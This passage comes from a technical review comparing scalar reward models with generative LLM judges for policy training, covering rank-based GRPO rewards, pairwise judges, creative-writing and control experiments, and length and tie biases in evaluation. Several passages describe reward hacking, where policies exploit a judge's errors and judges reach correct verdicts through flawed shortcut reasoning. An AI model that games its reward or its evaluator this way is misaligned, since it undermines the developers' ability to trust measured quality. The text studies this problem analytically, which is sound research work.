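Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison of scalar and generated verdicts. They trained a scalar reward model and a generative judge from the same starting model, Llama 3.2 3B, on about 40,500 human preferences from the HelpSteer3 dataset, then repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair matched in size and preference labels, but the judge had more information because it also learned from the annotators' written explanations, which a scalar model cannot reproduce.

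On two benchmarks of response pairs, the 3B generative judge picked the better response clearly more often than the scalar model. Each model then provided the rewards for training a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B. On AlpacaEval, the SFT baseline won 27.4% of comparisons, the policy trained with the scalar model won 30.5%, and the policy trained with the generative judge won 31.4%. The 0.9-point gap between the two trained policies is about seven responses out of 805, so the judge's better ranking had almost no effect on the policy.

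Wang, Zhu and colleagues blame the way they first turned the verdicts into rewards. The policy learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and rates each one against the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

This needs a number r for every response, and a judge that compares pairs doesn't directly provide one. The usual solution is to compare each response with a reference, here the policy's own most likely response, and use the judge's probability that the new response is better as r. That works badly if the judge reasons in writing first, because the verdict is settled by the end of the reasoning and the probability is close to 0 or 1.

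If the policy writes four responses and three beat the reference, the rewards are about 1, 1, 1 and 0, which GRPO normalizes to 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. The policy learns to avoid the worst response but doesn't learn which of the other three was best. Removing the judge's written reasoning makes its probabilities less extreme, but they partly measure how sure the judge is rather than how much better the response is.

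The researchers instead use only the order of the responses. The judge compares every pair in the group, and each response's reward is its number of wins. In a group of four with a clear order, the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which GRPO turns into 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Multiplying the wins by a constant does not change these values, because GRPO divides the constant out.

Two refinements deal with inconsistent verdicts. The judge can repeat each comparison eight times and take the majority verdict. If the results form a loop, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, an algorithm drops the least supported verdicts until a consistent order remains. In a variant of the method, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of responses from a reference policy, called anchors, and counts the response's wins.

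The table shows win rates for policies that reason before answering. The win rates are far lower than those in the previous table because this one uses a newer, much harder version of Arena-Hard.

| Reward | AlpacaEval, 3B | Arena-Hard, 3B | WildBench, 3B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | WildBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 30.5 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
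| Judge, probability | 31.4 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Judge, probability, no reasoning | 32.4 | 7.2 | 51.7 | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 |
| Judge, wins within the group | 36.4 | 8.8 | 55.6 | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Judge, wins against anchors | 35.8 | 9.8 | 56.8 | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
| Judge, wins against anchors, 8 votes | 37.5 | 10.2 | 58.2 | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

With the 3B judge, switching from probabilities to wins within the group added 5.0 points on AlpacaEval, while replacing the scalar model with the judge added 0.9. On WildBench, both ways of using the 8B judge's probabilities produced policies that scored within two points of the one trained with the scalar model, while using wins within the group produced a policy that scored 6.8 points above it. The method of converting verdicts into rewards seems to matter more than the choice between a judge and a scalar model.

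The main results lack an important control, which is a policy trained on ranks obtained by sorting a scalar reward model's scores. If that policy also improved by five points, the gain would come from rank-based rewards in general, not from anything specific to generative judges.

The judge also used far more computation than the scalar model. Comparing every pair of eight responses to a prompt takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each response with eight anchors takes 64. Anchors therefore save work only when there are few of them, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues present them as the option that needs less computation. With eight anchors and eight votes on each comparison, the judge writes out its reasoning 512 times per prompt, while the scalar model computes eight scores. An off-the-shelf judge could produce ranks the same way, with a similar multiple of its usual computation.

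It is also uncertain whether generative judges generally rank responses better than scalar reward models at this size. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a range of existing models on seven sets of response pairs. Three 8-billion-parameter scalar reward models averaged 66% to 69% accuracy. Two earlier 7-billion-parameter generative judges averaged 58% and 59%, and the researchers' own 7B judge averaged 63% (the paper's summary column gives 64.8%, but that doesn't match the average of the judge's seven scores). Off-the-shelf models of similar size scored 52% to 58%.

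The gap closed at larger sizes. Generative judges with 32 billion parameters reached 70% to 73% accuracy, against 72% for a 70B scalar model, and the best off-the-shelf judge, GPT-5, reached 75%. The models learned from different data, so these results don't isolate the effect of using a generative judge instead of a scalar model. But they suggest that a small scalar model is hard to beat, and that an off-the-shelf judge has to be much larger to match its accuracy.

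### A pairwise judge in a full-size training run

Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance tested a trained judge on a 70-billion-parameter policy. They trained the judge and a scalar reward model on 261,760 human comparisons. The judge answers yes or no to whether one response is better than another, without written reasoning, so its probabilities don't collapse as described above. During policy training, it compares each response with a stored reference response in both orders, and the reward is the average probability that the new response wins.

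On smaller models, the judge was right on 69.5% of held-out pairs from the training domain, compared with 65.8% for the scalar model. On unfamiliar prompts, the judge was right on 74.4% of pairs and the scalar model on 70.9%. The two were about equal on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs. The policy trained with the judge then scored 52.3 overall on ByteDance's internal tests, compared with 50.9 for the policy trained with the scalar model and ordinary PPO. On public benchmarks, the judge-trained policy gained 4.0 points on KORBench, a reasoning test, but lost 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. These tests measure whether answers are correct, so they are weak evidence of whether people would prefer the responses.

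The algorithm changed along with the reward, and the reference response may explain much of the gain. Comparing with a reference keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a response that already wins easily gets almost no extra reward for improving further. Xu, Zuo and colleagues credit this with reducing reward hacking. But a scalar model can also produce this kind of reward by taking the sigmoid of the difference between its scores for the two responses, and the paper gives the formula. The baseline in the main comparison was ordinary PPO without a reference.

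The choice of reference also affected the policy's score. In experiments on a smaller model, the researchers used a scalar reward model to choose references from several samples of the SFT baseline. The policy's overall score was 39.2 with a single random sample as the reference and 41.7 with the best of 30. It fell to 41.2 with the best of 50, perhaps because the scalar model was increasingly choosing responses that exploited its errors. Using the worst of five samples gave a score of 40.1, higher than with a random sample, which Xu, Zuo and colleagues attribute to the reference's quality varying less from prompt to prompt.

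One side experiment comes close to testing distillation directly. PPO's value model can't easily predict the outcome of a comparison without the reference. In one design, the researchers gave it the reference. In the other, they distilled the judge into a scalar model and trained the value model on that model's scores. The second design scored two to three points lower in five of six categories. The researchers conclude that distillation lost information, because the judge takes both responses as input and the scalar model takes only one.

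That may be right, but their formulas suggest another cause. The copy learns only the difference between two scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. In the second design, the value model predicts the copy's scores while the policy's reward comes from the original judge. Subtracting one from the other can leave an error unrelated to the response. Lee and colleagues' policies didn't have this problem because their value model predicted the same reward the policy received. The second design is also a limited test of a distilled reward, because the copy never rewarded the policy directly.

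### Off-the-shelf judges against trained ones

Raychev and colleagues studied creative writing, where no answer key exists. They took pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better. They trained a 32B Qwen3 model, called Gold, on 21,000 of these pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used Gold to label about 21,800 more pairs and trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

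The smaller judges were of two kinds. Answer-only judges output just a verdict and were trained with supervised fine-tuning. Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with GRPO, with a reward for reaching Gold's verdict. Each judge then supervised a policy's training with online DPO for about 460 steps. At every step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts and the judge compared them in both orders. Pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out were discarded.

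Gold also evaluated the policies. The researchers saved stories from each policy every ten steps, had Gold compare them, and fitted Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess. A gap of D points means that the higher-rated version wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so 0 points is an even match, 100 points is 64% and 400 points is 91%. One rating is set to zero and everything else is relative to it, so a rating has no meaning outside its own set of comparisons. A 4B policy with a trained 4B answer-only judge peaked at 961 in one set and 1,488 in another.

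Raychev and colleagues compared trained and off-the-shelf judges, using 4B models for both the judges and the policies. In answer-only mode, the policy with a trained judge peaked at 961 and the one with an off-the-shelf judge at 476. By the Elo formula, Gold would prefer the first policy's stories about 94% of the time. In thinking mode, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 and the other at 542, so Gold would prefer the first policy's stories about 82% of the time.

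The policy with the trained thinking judge then fell from its peak rating of 803 to 501 by step 460. The policy with the off-the-shelf thinking judge was at its peak of 542 at that step, but a 41-point lead means only a 56% win rate, and ten steps earlier the trained judge's policy had led by 577 to 414. Ratings that change this much in ten steps can't show which policy was better at the end. The fall from 803 is much larger, and Gold would prefer the policy's stories from its peak to those from step 460 about 85% of the time. A developer who stopped at the wrong moment would therefore have lost most of the benefit of training the judge.

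The trained judges had a big advantage in this test because they learned from Gold, the same model that later evaluated the policies. The 4B thinking judge agreed with Gold on 60% of story pairs before training and 83% after. Some of the gap between the policies must therefore reflect how closely each judge matched Gold's preferences. That is a good reason to train a judge if the developer wants stories that fit those preferences, but it isn't evidence that readers would find the stories better.

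The off-the-shelf judges were also given a very plain prompt that asked which reply "better fulfills the instruction" and listed no criteria for a good story. Given how much the prompt mattered in the checklist study, a more detailed one might have closed part of the gap.

The experiment could have answered the main question about distillation by also training a policy with Gold itself as the judge. The trained judges are distilled from Gold's stored verdicts. Raychev and colleagues give the update that uses Gold directly to compare the policy's stories as the ideal case, but they don't report a policy trained with it.

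Judge size also mattered. A 4B policy trained with the largest answer-only judge (14B) peaked at a rating of 1,719, compared with 1,488 with the 4B judge. Across the runs, doubling an answer-only judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, equivalent to a 69% win rate over the policy trained with the smaller judge. The gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy. Gains from larger thinking judges were less regular, and the policy trained with the 8B thinking judge peaked slightly above the one trained with the 14B.

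### Why the most accurate judge was not the best reward

On held-out story pairs, trained thinking judges agreed with Gold more often than trained answer-only judges at every size. But policies trained with the answer-only judges peaked higher in seven of eight matched settings, by 126 points on average. Similarly, a 4B thinking judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

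One reason could be that the two tests use different text. The accuracy test uses stories that people wrote, and the policy's stories move away from these as it trains. Between steps 320 and 460, the thinking policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from Gold fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but we would expect the ratings to move in opposite directions if the policy were exploiting its judge's mistakes.

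Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do, as a short calculation shows. The DPO loss is −log σ(βL), where L grows as the policy shifts towards the preferred story. A wrong label turns L into −L, and the gradients of the two losses differ by exactly

β · ∇L

The damage from one wrong label therefore depends on how strongly that pair affects the policy's parameters, so two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time can push a policy in quite different directions. Filtering adds to the difference because it removes the pairs on which a judge contradicts itself when the responses are reordered, and those pairs vary from judge to judge.

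Part of the problem may also be that the thinking judges were rewarded for correct verdicts regardless of their reasoning. A judge choosing between two options is right half the time by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared the critiques of several judges with those of human annotators and found that typically 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. For one 7B judge, the share was 44%.

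Chen and colleagues found that this problem got worse when they rewarded only the verdict during training. Their 8B judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.2% to 85.4%, but the share of verdicts that were right without the right evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. On RM-Bench, which includes polished but wrong responses, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. So a judge can improve on one set of pairs by learning shortcuts that fail on another, and a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of pairs.

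Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether better critiques lead to better policies. They trained two 7B judges on the same pairs, rewarding one only for the verdict and the other also for matching human critiques, then used each to train a policy with GRPO for 100 steps. Averaged over four language models acting as evaluators, the policy from the critique-trained judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. All four evaluators preferred it, but the margins varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro preferred it by 58% to 34%, and Kimi K2.5 by only 47% to 42%. The critique-trained judge was also more accurate on held-out pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether its policy won because of better reasoning or better verdicts.

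The reversal may instead have occurred because Gold favours policies trained by judges like itself, since Gold and the answer-only judges are all answer-only Qwen3 models. To check this, Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model make 80 comparisons between stories from the two modes' best policies, half for policies trained by 4B judges and half for those trained by 14B judges. It preferred the answer-only policy's story 42 times, which the researchers call inconclusive.

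Gold's ratings put the answer-only judges' policies ahead by 135 points with 4B judges and 269 points with 14B judges, which implies about 60 wins in 80 comparisons. The second evaluator preferred them in only 42, far fewer than expected even allowing for the small sample. With the 4B judges, it preferred the thinking policy 23 to 17.

The stories give another reason for doubt. At its peak, the 4B policy with the 4B answer-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line. A person reading twenty of them would notice this, but an evaluator that sees two at a time can't.

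## Comparisons in ethics, search and control tasks

For some tasks, a program can check whether the policy succeeded, so the result depends less on who rates it. Researchers have compared rewards on moral questions with an answer key, shopping searches with graded results, and games and simulated robot tasks with a set goal. Few of these experiments compare a prompted judge with a reward model distilled from that judge, but as a group they provide better evidence than the text experiments on why a learned reward might do better.

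### Ethical reasoning

Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained policies with a distilled reward model and with a prompted judge on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral scenarios labelled by people under five moral frameworks. They fine-tuned the policy, Google's open model Flan-T5-XL, on 3,000 examples and then trained it with PPO. For the distilled version, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose between pairs of written justifications, and they trained Pythia-410M, a very small model, on its choices. For the direct version, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS scored the policy's justifications during training, so the two versions differed in judge as well as method.

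The researchers trained a separate policy and reward model for each framework. The table shows how often each reward model ranked a pair of justifications in the labelled order, and how often each policy's moral choice matched the human label.

| Framework | Reward model's ranking accuracy | Untrained policy | SFT baseline | Distilled RLAIF | Direct RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 85.7% | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
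| Virtue ethics | 28.9% | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 64.1% | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
| Deontology | 69.4% | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Justice | 6.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

Neither method worked. Reinforcement learning wiped out nearly all the gains from fine-tuning, and the two methods never differed by more than 2.5 points. (The 96.9% for utilitarianism is probably inflated, because the position of the right answer gave it away.)

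The reward models also had problems. They preferred the justification labelled worse in 71.1% of virtue ethics pairs and 93.8% of justice pairs (the paper marks both figures as inverted). The researchers attribute this to the worse justifications being more detailed. Each test pair set a justification from Gemini, labelled better, against one from Llama 2, so a reward model could score very high or very low just by recognising one model's style.

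The win rates come from these same reward models, so they need even more caution.

| Framework | SFT vs untrained | Distilled vs SFT | Direct vs SFT | Direct vs distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 71.7% | 29.3% | 29.5% | 50.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 74.1% | 49.1% | 26.0% | 50.4% |
| Utilitarianism | 69.1% | 25.6% | 32.3% | 27.3% |
| Deontology | 83.2% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 50.8% |
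| Justice | 73.7% | 48.4% | 27.3% | 49.5% |

Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues attribute the PPO results to reward hacking and to a policy model too weak to produce answers the reward models would score highly. Neither explanation fits the evidence well. Reward hacking would raise the policy's scores from its reward model, but each reward model preferred the SFT baseline to the policy trained with it. The same architecture reached 78.6% on virtue ethics after fine-tuning, so it was capable of much better answers than it gave after PPO.

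Both rewards also gave low scores even to good responses. That alone shouldn't matter, because PPO's value model learns to predict low scores.

All ten trained policies finished within 1.6 points of the untrained model's accuracy. The match is most striking for utilitarianism, where the untrained model was right only a third of the time, well below chance, and both trained policies scored about the same. Collapse into generic answers wouldn't explain that match. It looks more as if PPO started from the untrained model and barely changed it, although the paper describes fine-tuning as the stage before PPO. That explanation is a guess, but whatever went wrong affected both methods, so the experiment can't show which reward is better. It doesn't count against Lee and colleagues' finding that direct RLAIF did better on summaries.

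### Search relevance

In *SHE*, Jiao, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade how well a product matches a search on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The model has 42 billion parameters, of which 3.5 billion are active at a time. It interprets the query and the product, compares their categories and attributes, and then grades the match as bad, middling or good.

The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter generative reward model to check the reasoning steps, first on 30,000 examples with human judgements and then with GRPO. In an appendix, they used macro F1 to compare it with a scalar reward model and with plain GRPO, which used neither reward model. For each grade, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that grade that are right with the share of items with that grade that it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over the grades, so a rare grade counts as much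 as a common one.

| Reward | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 77.04 |
| With a scalar reward model | 77.31 |
| With a generative reward model | 77.66 |

These gaps are too small to rank the two reward models. If exactly one of two policies is right on 10% of the roughly 13,000 test items, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.28 points, and macro F1 is usually noisier because some grades are rare. The generative model's lead of 0.35 points over the scalar one is little more than one standard error. Its lead of 0.62 over plain GRPO is about two, so it might be real, but the researchers report no repeated training runs, and differences between runs would add more variation.

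Even a clear win would be weak evidence about prompted judges, since both reward models were trained. In the appendix, Jiao and colleagues don't describe how they trained the scalar model or how large it was. They do give a practical reason to prefer the generative model: they couldn't tell why the scalar model gave the scores it did.

### Learning from a handful of examples

In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a prompted GPT-3 was clearly a better source of reward than a small neural network in the games studied. GPT-3 received a few examples of the behaviour a user wanted and answered, after each game, whether the policy had behaved that way. Its yes or no became the reward. The network was trained on the same examples. It was not a distilled reward model, because it learned from the user's labels rather than GPT-3's.

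In the Ultimatum Game, another player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the policy accepts or rejects the offer. If it rejects, neither player gets anything. One simulated user wanted the policy to reject any offer below 30% of the total. In DealOrNoDeal, the policy bargains over books, hats and balls in a certain style, such as stubborn or competitive. The table shows averages over the different goals and three training runs. The researchers could measure accuracy because they had written each goal as a rule, which neither reward source saw.

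| Task | Measure | Small network | Prompted GPT-3 | Policy trained on the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | Accuracy of reward | 67% | 91% | – |
| Ultimatum Game | Accuracy of policy | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | Accuracy of reward | 50% | 90% | – |
| DealOrNoDeal | Accuracy of policy | 33% | 80% | 84% |

GPT-3's lead depends on how little training data the network had. With ten examples of the Ultimatum Game, the two rewards did about equally well. With one example and a short explanation, which the network couldn't take as input, GPT-3 did better. Its accuracy fell by 32% on average when the researchers removed the explanation. In DealOrNoDeal, the network was trained on three negotiations and would have needed hundreds more to match GPT-3.

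GPT-3 could have labelled those negotiations itself. A reward model distilled from those labels, with 90% of them correct, might have come close to GPT-3. The experiment therefore shows that a large model's general knowledge helps when labels are scarce, but it doesn't show that the model has to judge every game during training.

The result also depended on the size of the judge. Kwon and colleagues tried GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Its rewards were more accurate than the network's, but the policies trained on them were slightly worse.

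A reward model can be fairly accurate and still train a policy poorly, as happened with the "versatile" negotiation style, which requires the policy never to repeat a proposal. The reward network labeled 96% of negotiations as not versatile, and since most of them did break the rule, its accuracy was similar to GPT-3's. But a policy that gets a negative label almost every time can't learn which behavior earns a positive one, and the policy trained with the network did much worse than the one trained with GPT-3.

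### Comparisons against raw scores

Learned rewards do better than prompted judges in robot control, although the best-known experiment doesn't test quite what it seems to. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to reward policies on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. The judge was Gemini Pro, except on the cloth task, where it did badly and the researchers used GPT-4V.

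In the proposed method, the judge compares two images from the policy's attempts and picks the one closer to the goal. A reward model trains on these choices while the policy trains. On the drawer, ball and cube tasks, for example, the judge labels 40 new pairs after every 4,000 steps, and the updated reward model then rescores all the stored experience. In the alternative, the judge scores one image at a time from 0 to 1.

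The policy trained on comparisons did better on all seven tasks, averaged over five runs. It matched a policy trained on comparisons from the hand-written reward function on every task except cloth folding. The paper shows the results as learning curves, without a table of final success rates. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a partial replication with a newer Gemini model. Its results were similar on the drawer and cube tasks but lower on the ball task.

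Wang, Sun and colleagues argue for learning a reward from comparisons because raw scores "can be noisy and inconsistent". But they also fitted a reward model to the raw scores instead of giving them directly to the policy. Their experiment therefore compares two kinds of label for a learned reward, not a learned reward with a prompted judge.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) compared prompted judges with distilled reward models in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. In one version, they used the language model's score for each observation as the reward. In the other, the language model compared pairs of observations, and they trained a reward model on its preferences. They tested both on web tasks, the word game Wordle, robot control and NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game. Llama 3 judged text and PaliGemma, a small vision-language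 model, judged images.

Averaged over ten runs, only the learned reward worked in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on the web tasks, where episodes are short, but much worse on NetHack. This is the clearest advantage for a learned reward over direct scores in any of these domains. However, the two methods again asked the language model different questions, since direct scoring had it rate one observation and the learned reward relied on it comparing two.

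### Does fitting average out the noise?

The usual explanation for these wins is that a fitted model smooths out the judge's mistakes. To see when it would, write the judge's score for an input x as

s(x) = q(x) + b(x) + e

where q is the true quality, b is an error the judge makes every time it sees x, and e is a random error that changes from call to call. A reward model can't predict e, so it learns roughly the average score of similar inputs. Averaging n independent scores cuts the spread of the random error from σ to σ/√n.

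For example, suppose two states differ by 0.05 in true quality, and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.2. A single score for each state puts them in the right order 57% of the time. Averaging 25 scores for each raises this to 81%.

The consistent error b is harder to remove. It will tend to cancel across similar inputs if it varies haphazardly from one input to the next, but if it follows a pattern, such as a preference for long answers, the reward model will learn the pattern. A reward model can also lose an error it cannot represent, as Lee and colleagues' reward model probably did with position bias.

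One objection is that reinforcement learning already averages over many responses in each update. With enough responses, random errors that average to zero cancel out, so they mostly just slow training down. Haphazard errors in b are more dangerous, because a judge that overrates a particular state will do so every time, and the policy can learn to keep returning to it. Smoothing should help most with these errors.

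*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) comes closest to testing the argument. Its method has a language model rank states, sometimes repeatedly, and fits a score to the rankings. The policy is rewarded based on changes in this score, so it gets little signal where the judge's rankings conflict. With Mixtral, the least consistent judge in the study, fitting a score to five queries trained policies faster and to higher rewards than using five queries directly, over five runs. This supports the argument, but fitting also did better when each method used a single query, so the gain didn't depend on repeating the question. Some of it may come from rewarding changes in the score instead of the score itself.

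On the drawer task, Wang, Sun and colleagues found that the judge gave most images a score of 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything. Averaging can't fix this, because the problem is missing information rather than random noise. Asking which of two images is closer to an open drawer avoids the problem, because one can be closer even if both deserve a 0. Viswanathan and colleagues' 72B judge had the same problem at the top of its scale.

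*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) compares two reward methods that use the same question to the judge. As a policy plays NetHack, Llama 3.1 8B labels the game's messages as helpful or unhelpful for making progress. One method stores these labels in a lookup table and gives no reward for a message that isn't there. The other trains a small classifier on the labels while the policy plays, so it can also reward messages the judge hasn't labeled.

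The classifier did better in every setting, but only modestly. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its ability to generalise. The judge can typically label no more than 0.04% of the policy's observations, although many early messages repeat, which helps the lookup table. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, the lookup table's performance dropped sharply, while the classifier's barely changed. A classifier can also smooth out wrong labels, but noise alone wouldn't make the lookup table so dependent on the number of labels, so the main benefit here is probably that the classifier covers observations the judge never labelled.

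### Agreement with the results on text

Lee and colleagues and Guo and colleagues found that prompting a judge during training beat a distilled reward model on text, but in control tasks the learned reward wins. The number of rewards needed in training explains much of this difference. Zheng and colleagues trained each policy for two billion steps, far too many for a language model to judge one by one. A summarization policy gets only one reward per summary, so it is practical for the judge to read them all.

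Most of the learned rewards in control were also updated during training. Both Wang, Sun and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues kept retraining theirs on the policy's latest behaviour, whereas the reward models that lost to prompted judges on text were fixed. When Klissarov and colleagues tried a prompt designed to encourage exploration in NetHack, performance collapsed if they collected all the preferences before training, and collecting them during training solved the problem. These results fit the evidence that fixed reward models go stale on text, and Asghari and colleagues' finding that a continually updated reward model beat training directly on the labels.

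The two sets of results differ on which format works better. He and colleagues found that judges agreed with people more often when scoring summaries one at a time, whereas comparisons worked better on robot tasks. Position bias hurt comparisons on text, and scores stuck at zero hurt scoring on at least one robot task, so neither format is likely to be best everywhere.

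## How the policies were evaluated

The games and robot tasks used a rule to determine whether a policy had succeeded. In the text experiments, a person or a language model chose between two responses, so the win rates depend on who chose, how they voted and what besides quality influenced them.

### Response length

Preference training tends to make responses longer. The summaries that Lee and colleagues sent to raters averaged 164 characters for the policy trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels, 161 for the policy trained on human feedback and 132 for the SFT baseline. Raters tend to favour longer responses, so some of the trained policies' wins may be due to length alone.

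To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

log-odds that raters prefer A = a + b · (length of A's response / length of B's response)

They then read off the prediction at a ratio of 1.0, which estimates how often A would win if both responses were equally long.

| Task | Policy A | Policy B | Raw win rate | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Direct, XS judge | SFT baseline | 74% | 65% |
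| Summaries | Distilled, XS judge | SFT baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries | Direct, XS judge | Distilled, XS judge | 60% | 56% |
| Summaries | Distilled, L judge | SFT baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | Human feedback | SFT baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | Distilled, L judge | SFT baseline | 63% | 61% |

The adjustment takes nine points off both XS policies' win rates against the baseline, so the gap between them stays at six points. The direct policy's head-to-head win rate falls from 60% to 56%, which cuts its margin over an even split by 40%. The adjusted figures are also more consistent with each other than the raw ones. Under a Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 65% and 59% against the baseline imply a head-to-head win rate of 56%, which matches the adjusted result.

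In the table, the distilled L policy's summaries were about 24% longer than the baseline's, and adjusting for length lowered its win rate by 12 points. As a rough estimate, then, an extra 10% of length adds about five points in a close contest. If the same rate applied between the two XS policies, the direct policy's summaries would be only about 7% longer than the distilled policy's.

Lee and colleagues call the length adjustment imperfect because it assumes that the regression has learned the true relationship between length and preference. Length and content are also hard to separate in a summary. In one of their examples, the SFT baseline wrote only that the author had bought a gaming PC without telling his mother, who wanted him to return it. The RLAIF summary added the price, the shared family card and the mother's fear of getting ripped off. It is longer because it covers more, so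 the adjustment may count some of that improvement as bias.

The length ratio is also asymmetric. It is 1 for summaries of equal length, 1 higher when a summary is twice as long as its rival, and only 0.5 lower when it is half as long. Fitting A against B could therefore give a different answer from fitting B against A. Using the logarithm of the ratio would avoid this.

The adjusted figures also vary between experiments. The recipe with PaLM 2 Large's labels scored 71% and 67% against the baseline in two experiments, but adjustment lowered these scores to 59% and 63%, reversing their order. For human feedback, adjustment lowered the score from 73% to 61% in one session and from 74% to 67% in another. A six-point change would erase the direct policy's adjusted lead over the distilled one.

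To account for length, Guo and colleagues instead sorted each policy's summaries into six groups by length and plotted each group's average human rating against its average length. Online DPO scored higher than offline DPO, RLHF and RLAIF at the same length. This method doesn't assume a particular curve relating rating to length, and it compares policies across a range of lengths instead of at one point. But the groups contain summaries of different posts, and posts that need long summaries may be harder to summarise well. If raters saw about 100 posts, each group had only about 17 summaries.

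The bigger problem is that Guo and colleagues corrected for length only in the human ratings of summaries, and raters never saw the policy that combined online DPO with a fixed reward model. The OAIF policy's win over that policy is the best evidence for prompting a judge during training, but the comparison was not corrected for length, even though Guo and colleagues say that OAIF produces significantly longer responses.

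Results from He and colleagues suggest that longer replies aren't always better. On harmless dialogue, replies from the policies trained online averaged between 29 and 51 characters, compared with 115 for offline DPO, and the shorter replies won more often. On helpful dialogue, online DPO's replies averaged 654 characters, compared with 275 for offline DPO, and the longer replies won more often. A length correction fitted to one task therefore shouldn't be applied to another.

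### Votes, rankings and pairwise choices

Even when the responses and raters stay the same, the win rate depends on how researchers count. Guo and colleagues' comparison of online and offline DPO on summaries seems to cover 91 posts, of which online DPO won 58, offline DPO won 7, and 26 were ties. Those results support several different win rates for online DPO:

| Way of counting | Online DPO's result |
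|---|---|
| First among four policies | 58% |
| Wins over offline DPO, with ties counting for neither | 64% |
| Ties split evenly | 78% |
| Ties left out | 89% |
| Gemini Pro's choice between the two, without ties | 82% |

Lee and colleagues' raters had to rank responses without ties, so they picked a winner even when two summaries were equally good. If raters choose at random in those cases, the result is close to splitting the ties evenly. The 78% is therefore the most comparable to Lee and colleagues' win rates, and the 58% is the least comparable.

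Even the 78% isn't quite comparable, because Guo and colleagues averaged three raters' scores before deciding which policy won on each post. Averaging removes some disagreement and widens the margin. For example, if each of three raters independently prefers A 60% of the time, the majority prefers A 65% of the time. If each prefers A 74% of the time, the majority prefers it 83% of the time. Lee and colleagues don't describe combining their raters' rankings this way.

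The four-way vote also has a different break-even point, since four equally good policies would each come first 25% of the time, or less if some posts end in ties. If a policy has odds of w to 1 against each of three equal rivals, it wins w/(w + 1) of its pairwise comparisons but comes first in w/(w + 3) of the four-way votes. A policy that wins 74% of pairwise comparisons has a w of 2.85, so it would come first in 49% of the four-way votes.

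This conversion fails when the competing policies produce similar outputs. Lee and colleagues noticed that their RLAIF and RLHF policies often wrote similar summaries. If the same happened in Guo and colleagues' experiment, the RLAIF and RLHF policies would often have earned the same score, and a shared first place presumably counts as a tie, which is a win for neither. The two policies' 3% and 6% shares are therefore very weak evidence of how they would have done in pairwise comparisons.

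Lee and colleagues used a third format for harmless dialogue because many responses were equally safe and so hard to rank. Raters judged each response separately as harmless or harmful. They rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT baseline. If the failures of RLAIF and the SFT baseline were unrelated, about 61% of response pairs would be ties. The RLAIF policy's win rate over the baseline would then be 62% with ties split and 80% with ties left out.

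### Sample size and significance

A standard formula gives the number of independent comparisons needed to distinguish a true win rate p from an even split:

n = [1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

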